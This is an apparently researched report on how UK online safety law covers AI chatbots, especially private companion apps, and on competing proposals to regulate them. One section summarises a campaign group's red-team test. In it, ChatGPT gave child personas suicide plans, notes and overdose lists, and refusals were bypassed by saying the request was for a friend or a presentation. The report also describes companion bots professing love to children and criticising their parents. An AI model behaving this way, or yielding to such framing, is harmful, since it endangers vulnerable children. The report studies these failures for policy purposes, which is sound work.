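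Finally, the companion starts to generate explicit images. The company must now use highly effective age assurance to keep children from them. It could apparently apply the check to the image tool alone, because the duty concerns access to the images. If a user posts one of the images in the public library, it also becomes user-generated content. The age-assurance duty does not cover the companion's written sexual messages. If the company had added only explicit images to the original private app, the age check would have been its only safety duty under the Act, which still would not have covered the messages about self-harm.

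### A test of ChatGPT with 13-year-old personas

In the Lords debate, Colville described a test that he credited to the Online Safety Act Network. He said the Network opened a ChatGPT-5 account posing as a 13-year-old. Within two minutes the chatbot was discussing mental health and eating disorders and giving advice on how to self-harm "safely". Within 40 minutes it had produced a list of pills for an overdose.

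The Network does not appear to have published such a test, and Colville may have named the wrong organisation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a very similar test that August. Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of CCDH's report, gives the same results at the same two times. In the Lords on 4 November, Baroness Berger had cited a CCDH report on ChatGPT's advice to teenagers (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

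For CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), researchers created three ChatGPT accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds in the United States: one depressed and suicidal, one fixated on losing weight, and one interested in alcohol and drugs. They used each account for a conversation of up to two hours that included 20 prompts on its subject. ChatGPT produced a dangerously restrictive diet within 20 minutes, a suicide plan within 65 and suicide notes within 72. It had no effective age check, and the researchers could often get round its refusals by saying that the information was for a friend or a presentation.

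To test this on a larger scale, CCDH sent each prompt 20 times through the model's developer interface. It judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. In a separate comparison after OpenAI released GPT-5, also in August 2025, CCDH judged 53% of GPT-5's responses harmful, against 43% for GPT-4, according to slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026).

These results are good evidence that ChatGPT could give dangerous help to a user presented as a child and that its safeguards were easy to avoid. They do not show how often real children received such help, because the researchers chose prompts about dangerous subjects and kept prompting. The researchers tested models from 2025, so the results also cannot show how ChatGPT behaves now.

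We can learn much less from CCDH's test about whether the Act covers ChatGPT. The imaginary teenagers were American, but if a child in Britain received the same answers, the Act could cover them only as search results, because no other user would encounter them and none was pornographic. CCDH's summary of its method does not mention web search. If ChatGPT had consulted websites to list the pills, the list could be a search result, and OpenAI might have duties to protect a child from it. A suicide note that the model composes for one user is much harder to describe as a search result.

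Ofcom has since begun its own research. It said in its *Transparency notice* (2026), published in June, that its researchers would create accounts on chatbots including ChatGPT, Grok, My AI and Talkie, in connection with its duties under the Act. This research does not commit Ofcom to the view that the Act regulates the chatbots it studies.

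## How Woods and others would regulate the missing chatbots

Woods does not appear to have published a scheme for regulating the chatbots that the Act misses. The best guide to how she might approach them is her evidence to two parliamentary committees in 2026, which covered online services in general. Others had more specific plans. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who founded the children's charity 5Rights, wanted to make it a crime to supply certain chatbots. The government wanted a power to bring chatbots under the Act by regulations.

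### Woods's evidence to Parliament

On 11 March 2026 Woods told MPs considering a ban on social media for under-16s that the scope of any regulatory regime affects both how well it works and what side effects it has (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Social media age restrictions*, 2026, transcript). She gave the example of Australia's age limit, which leaves out WhatsApp and many games. The Australians had wanted to avoid restricting speech too much, but children were already using the excluded services and having problems there. She added that a law can be disproportionate because it does too little, since restricting speech is hard to justify if the restriction does not achieve its aim. The same argument could apply to a law that covers a chatbot with web search but not a companion chatbot without it, though Woods did not make that comparison.

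She then turned to safety by design, which means removing or reducing a hazard when a product is designed. Under section 1(3), the Act's duties aim to make regulated services "safe by design", but Woods pointed out that the Act does not clearly define the phrase. She suggested setting down some principles, modelled on product safety rules in other fields. Under those rules, a company must first try to design the hazard out. It may turn to mitigating and managing the hazard only when it has exhausted that possibility, and remedying the harm comes last.

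Woods also said she would prefer to make at least some products safer for all ages. "I do not accept that adults are bulletproof," she told the MPs. With better general standards and extra protection for children, legal protection would drop less sharply at 16.

At the hearing, Kidron called chatbots an emerging harm. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, described companion bots as sycophantic products that keep people online and cut them off from everyone else, and asked whether any amount of regulation could stop them doing damage. Kidron answered, and the chair moved on before Woods had responded to the question.

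In November the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked Woods whether the Act needed fundamental reform. Ofcom had just reported no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. Woods wanted to keep the Act's approach. She still thought it fair to hold companies responsible for the design choices they control, and she said a law based on principles works better for new technology. She also argued that an entirely new regime would discourage companies from complying with the present one and take time to have any effect.

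This is compatible with wanting the Act to cover more services. Woods was defending its method of regulation, and she acknowledged that it "looks at a particular segment of the market". She complained to the BBC that the Act misses some services.

Woods was less satisfied with how Ofcom had used the Act. She had assumed the regulator would go further without explicit instructions, but its codes concentrate on taking down illegal content and checking ages, both of which the Act specifically requires. She did not mention chatbots in this answer, but if she is right about Ofcom, extending the Act to them without a clear instruction on design could produce another code that is mostly about takedown.

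### What a design duty would ask of a companion chatbot

Takedown works poorly for companion chatbots. When a social network removes a post, it protects everyone who has not yet seen it. A companion's message has one reader, who sees it immediately. Nobody else is there to report it, and a child who is attached to the companion may not want to. Much of the harmful content is also lawful, so a duty to remove illegal content would not apply when a chatbot tells a child that it loves him or criticises his parents, as one on Character.AI did.

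Woods has not said what her order of steps would require of a companion chatbot, but one can apply it. Before launch, the company would have to ask why its companion declares love to children or discourages them from leaving a conversation. It might find that it had trained the model to prolong conversations, and change that training. It might instead decide not to offer romantic characters to children. For the risks that remained, it could detect talk of suicide, drop the character's persona and direct the user to a helpline, but adding a helpline message would not replace the review before launch. Remedies would include a complaints process run by people and a way for families to obtain records of the conversations.

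The principle is harder to apply when the hazard is also what attracts people to the product. Many users want a companion because they can become attached to it, and no company can list in advance everything a language model might write. The law would need to specify how much a company must do before it has exhausted the first step. Woods did not give the MPs a test for this. One option is to borrow the rule from her original model, the Health and Safety at Work Act, under which a company can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. By that standard, a company probably could not refuse to protect children merely because they would spend less time on the app.

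The most drastic design duty would keep a companion chatbot off the market until the company had shown that it was safe. Woods listed taking a product off the market "until it is proven safe" as one thing people might mean by a ban, but did not recommend it for any particular product.

### Kidron's offences and the government's power

The Crime and Policing Bill was well advanced when the Grok scandal put more pressure on ministers to regulate chatbots. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, told the opposition on 2 March that the Online Safety Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. The government's amendment would let the Secretary of State use regulations to bring the unregulated services under the Act later.

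Kidron proposed criminal offences that would apply directly. Parallel Parliament reproduces one of her amendments, which concerned chatbots that promote terrorism or real-world violence, threaten national security or encourage activity that endangers the public. The amendment would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that produced such content, to supply one without assessing the risk, or to release one without acting on the risks the company had found. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. Kidron told peers about tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which eight out of 10 chatbots would help plan shootings in the United States.

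Her definition of a chatbot covered generative AI designed to mimic human conversation, whether or not users could share content or search the web, so it would include a private companion. The risk assessment offences applied before release, which was close to the order of steps Woods had described a week earlier. The supply offence was cruder because, as drafted, it did not mention intention or set a minimum number of bad answers. A company that had tested its chatbot carefully might still have committed a crime.

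The House of Lords approved the chatbot offences on 18 March, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. Figueiredo (2026), in *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*, wrote that the Lords had chosen campaigners' proposals over the government's preferred approach.

When the Bill returned to the Commons, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones asked MPs to reject Kidron's amendments. In the debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, she said regulation was more effective and proportionate than criminal law and would apply to companies abroad. She also said the government's power was broader because it could cover image generators and AI toys, which the amendments would miss. Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, replied that the government was concentrating on taking down illegal content when companies should prevent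 the harm. She said nobody waits until a plane has crashed to think about its safety features. Jones agreed that companies should design out addictive and manipulative features, but said the difficulty was how to require it. She offered a report by the end of the year on progress towards regulations.

Parallel Parliament records that on 16 April Kidron asked peers to insist on her amendments, saying that she had been "met with process, not action". The offences she proposed do not appear to have become law. Section 248 of the final *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains the government's power, and section 249 contains the progress-reporting duty that ministers had offered as a substitute. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) lists new offences for tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but no general chatbot offence.

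Woods did not endorse either plan when she spoke to MPs in March, although Kidron mentioned her own amendment at the same hearing. Both women advise the Online Safety Act Network. Kidron told peers that 45 expert organisations supported her amendments, but she did not name them, so her speech does not show whether the Network was among them.

### What regulations could do

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act. It allows the Secretary of State to amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act to reduce risks from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of the service can do so. A private companion app would qualify even if it had no character library or web search.

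The power could also settle several arguments about existing services. It lets ministers change any provision that mentions a bot or automated tool, which would include the rules on whether a chatbot's reply counts as a user's content. Ministers could also say whose intention matters when a machine's output looks like an offence. This would help with a problem Kidron raised, that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person and so have no perpetrator to pursue.

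Dinenage's criticism of takedown applies only partly to this power. Section 216A expressly allows duties about the design and operation of an AI service, so ministers could require a company to test its model and change it before release. But those duties must relate to illegal content or priority offences.

Kidron's complaint about enforcement has a similar answer. Regulations can give Ofcom its usual powers over AI services, including the power to fine, and can require companies to run complaints procedures. But section 216A does not guarantee that parents can take an individual complaint elsewhere if the company rejects it, and Ofcom does not resolve such complaints under the present Act.

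Copying the existing duties could also carry over a dispute about whether they require proactive scanning. Damian Collins, who chaired the joint committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom denies that the Act obliges platforms to scan proactively for illegal content. He thinks it plainly does. Jones told MPs that services such as Grok would have to remove illegal intimate images proactively. If the regulations apply the same wording to chatbots, ministers may expect more from the duty than Ofcom is prepared to enforce.

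### Objections to extending the Act

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act he considers too prescriptive already. The new power supports his prediction, since it allows different rules for different kinds of AI service and for different tools within one service. Kidron also wants simpler law but disagrees with him about its scope. She told MPs in March that the law should be "broader and simpler" and based on a duty of care. Woods's argument about delay is a reason to accept some added complexity for now, because replacing the Act would leave companies waiting for new rules. Fava's objection is strongest against regulations that copy rules for social networks and then add exceptions for chatbots.

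England and Fox (2026) raise a constitutional objection in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*, a briefing for the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament. They object that ministers can rewrite an Act through regulations, which Parliament can approve or reject but not amend. The government also introduced the power after the Bill had completed its main stages in the Commons. Ministers said they intended to regulate companies, but England and Fox argue that the wording would let a future government do much more. They cite Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who noted that ministers could create offences for users who possess or distribute certain AI tools. Hall also doubted that Parliament could make an informed choice at "break-neck speed" about this power and a related one in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill.

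The government replied that it needed flexibility to consult and then act quickly, and Hanson reminded peers that they could reject the regulations. England and Fox answer that the government could have finished consulting and then passed a short bill, which can take only weeks. They also warn that courts, which cannot strike down an Act, can strike down regulations that breach human rights or exceed the power Parliament granted.

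Woods and Perrin's 2019 proposal would have let an independent regulator update the list of services without new legislation. Section 216A gives that job to a minister, so their proposal is not evidence that Woods supports the power.

Campaigners' more basic objection is that much of the harm is legal. Kidron complained that the government's amendment dealt only with illegal content and did not address coercion. Section 216A refers to the Act's illegal content duties but not to its duties to protect children from harmful but lawful material. A companion app that ministers brought under the Act this way could therefore owe children less protection than a social network, even if it gave a 13-year-old dangerous dieting advice.

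Australia has wider rules. Its eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that codes introduced that week covered chatbots and AI companions. Companies may not let them give under-18s sexually explicit content or material on self-harm, suicidal thoughts or disordered eating, even if that content is legal.

The UK government has another power it could use against lawful harm. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 allows ministers to restrict children's access to particular internet services or features, and England and Fox think these could include generative AI. The relevant part of the Act, *Online safety etc*, requires the Secretary of State to use the power after a national consultation, in whatever way they consider appropriate. Ministers could perhaps keep children away from companion chatbots or limit the hours they spend on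 them. That would protect children but not vulnerable adults, and Woods has said she would prefer to make at least some products safer for everyone.

### The position in December 2026

Both Acts received Royal Assent at the end of April (Stephenson Harwood). The power to extend the Online Safety Act took effect immediately, but it imposes no duties on chatbot companies until ministers make regulations. In May, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pressed the government to deal with chatbots that use closed databases, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, confirmed on 5 June that the government was using the new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the illegal content duties (Parallel Parliament).

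The government's public announcements since then have mostly been about social media and phones. On 15 June it announced a social media ban for under-16s. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *New rules to protect children online* (2026) says the government plans to use the Australian model and does not intend to include messaging services such as WhatsApp. Woods had warned MPs about the same exclusion in March. The department expects to lay the first regulations before the end of the year and introduce the changes in spring 2027. These plans have not changed companies' current obligations, as Ofcom's Oliver Griffiths reminded them in August (Griffiths (2026), *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*).

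On 8 September the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised legislation to make major technology companies build protections for children into devices. Nandy (2026), in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, also said that the government would require apps used by children to stop children from seeing or sharing nudity. Her statement did not mention chatbots. The requirement for apps might affect a companion chatbot that generates nude pictures, but it would not stop one from sending a child written sexual messages.

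In November the government published draft changes to Ofcom's codes in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). These changes cannot bring an unregulated chatbot into scope, because the codes apply only to services the Act already covers.

By early December, ministers do not appear to have laid any draft regulations under section 216A. The government gave speed as a reason for the power, but so far the power has not led to faster regulation. Section 249 requires ministers to report their progress to Parliament by 31 December if they have not laid a draft before then, but it sets no deadline for the regulations themselves. Until regulations take effect, private companion chatbots that meet none of the Act's sharing, search and pornography tests remain outside its safety duties.
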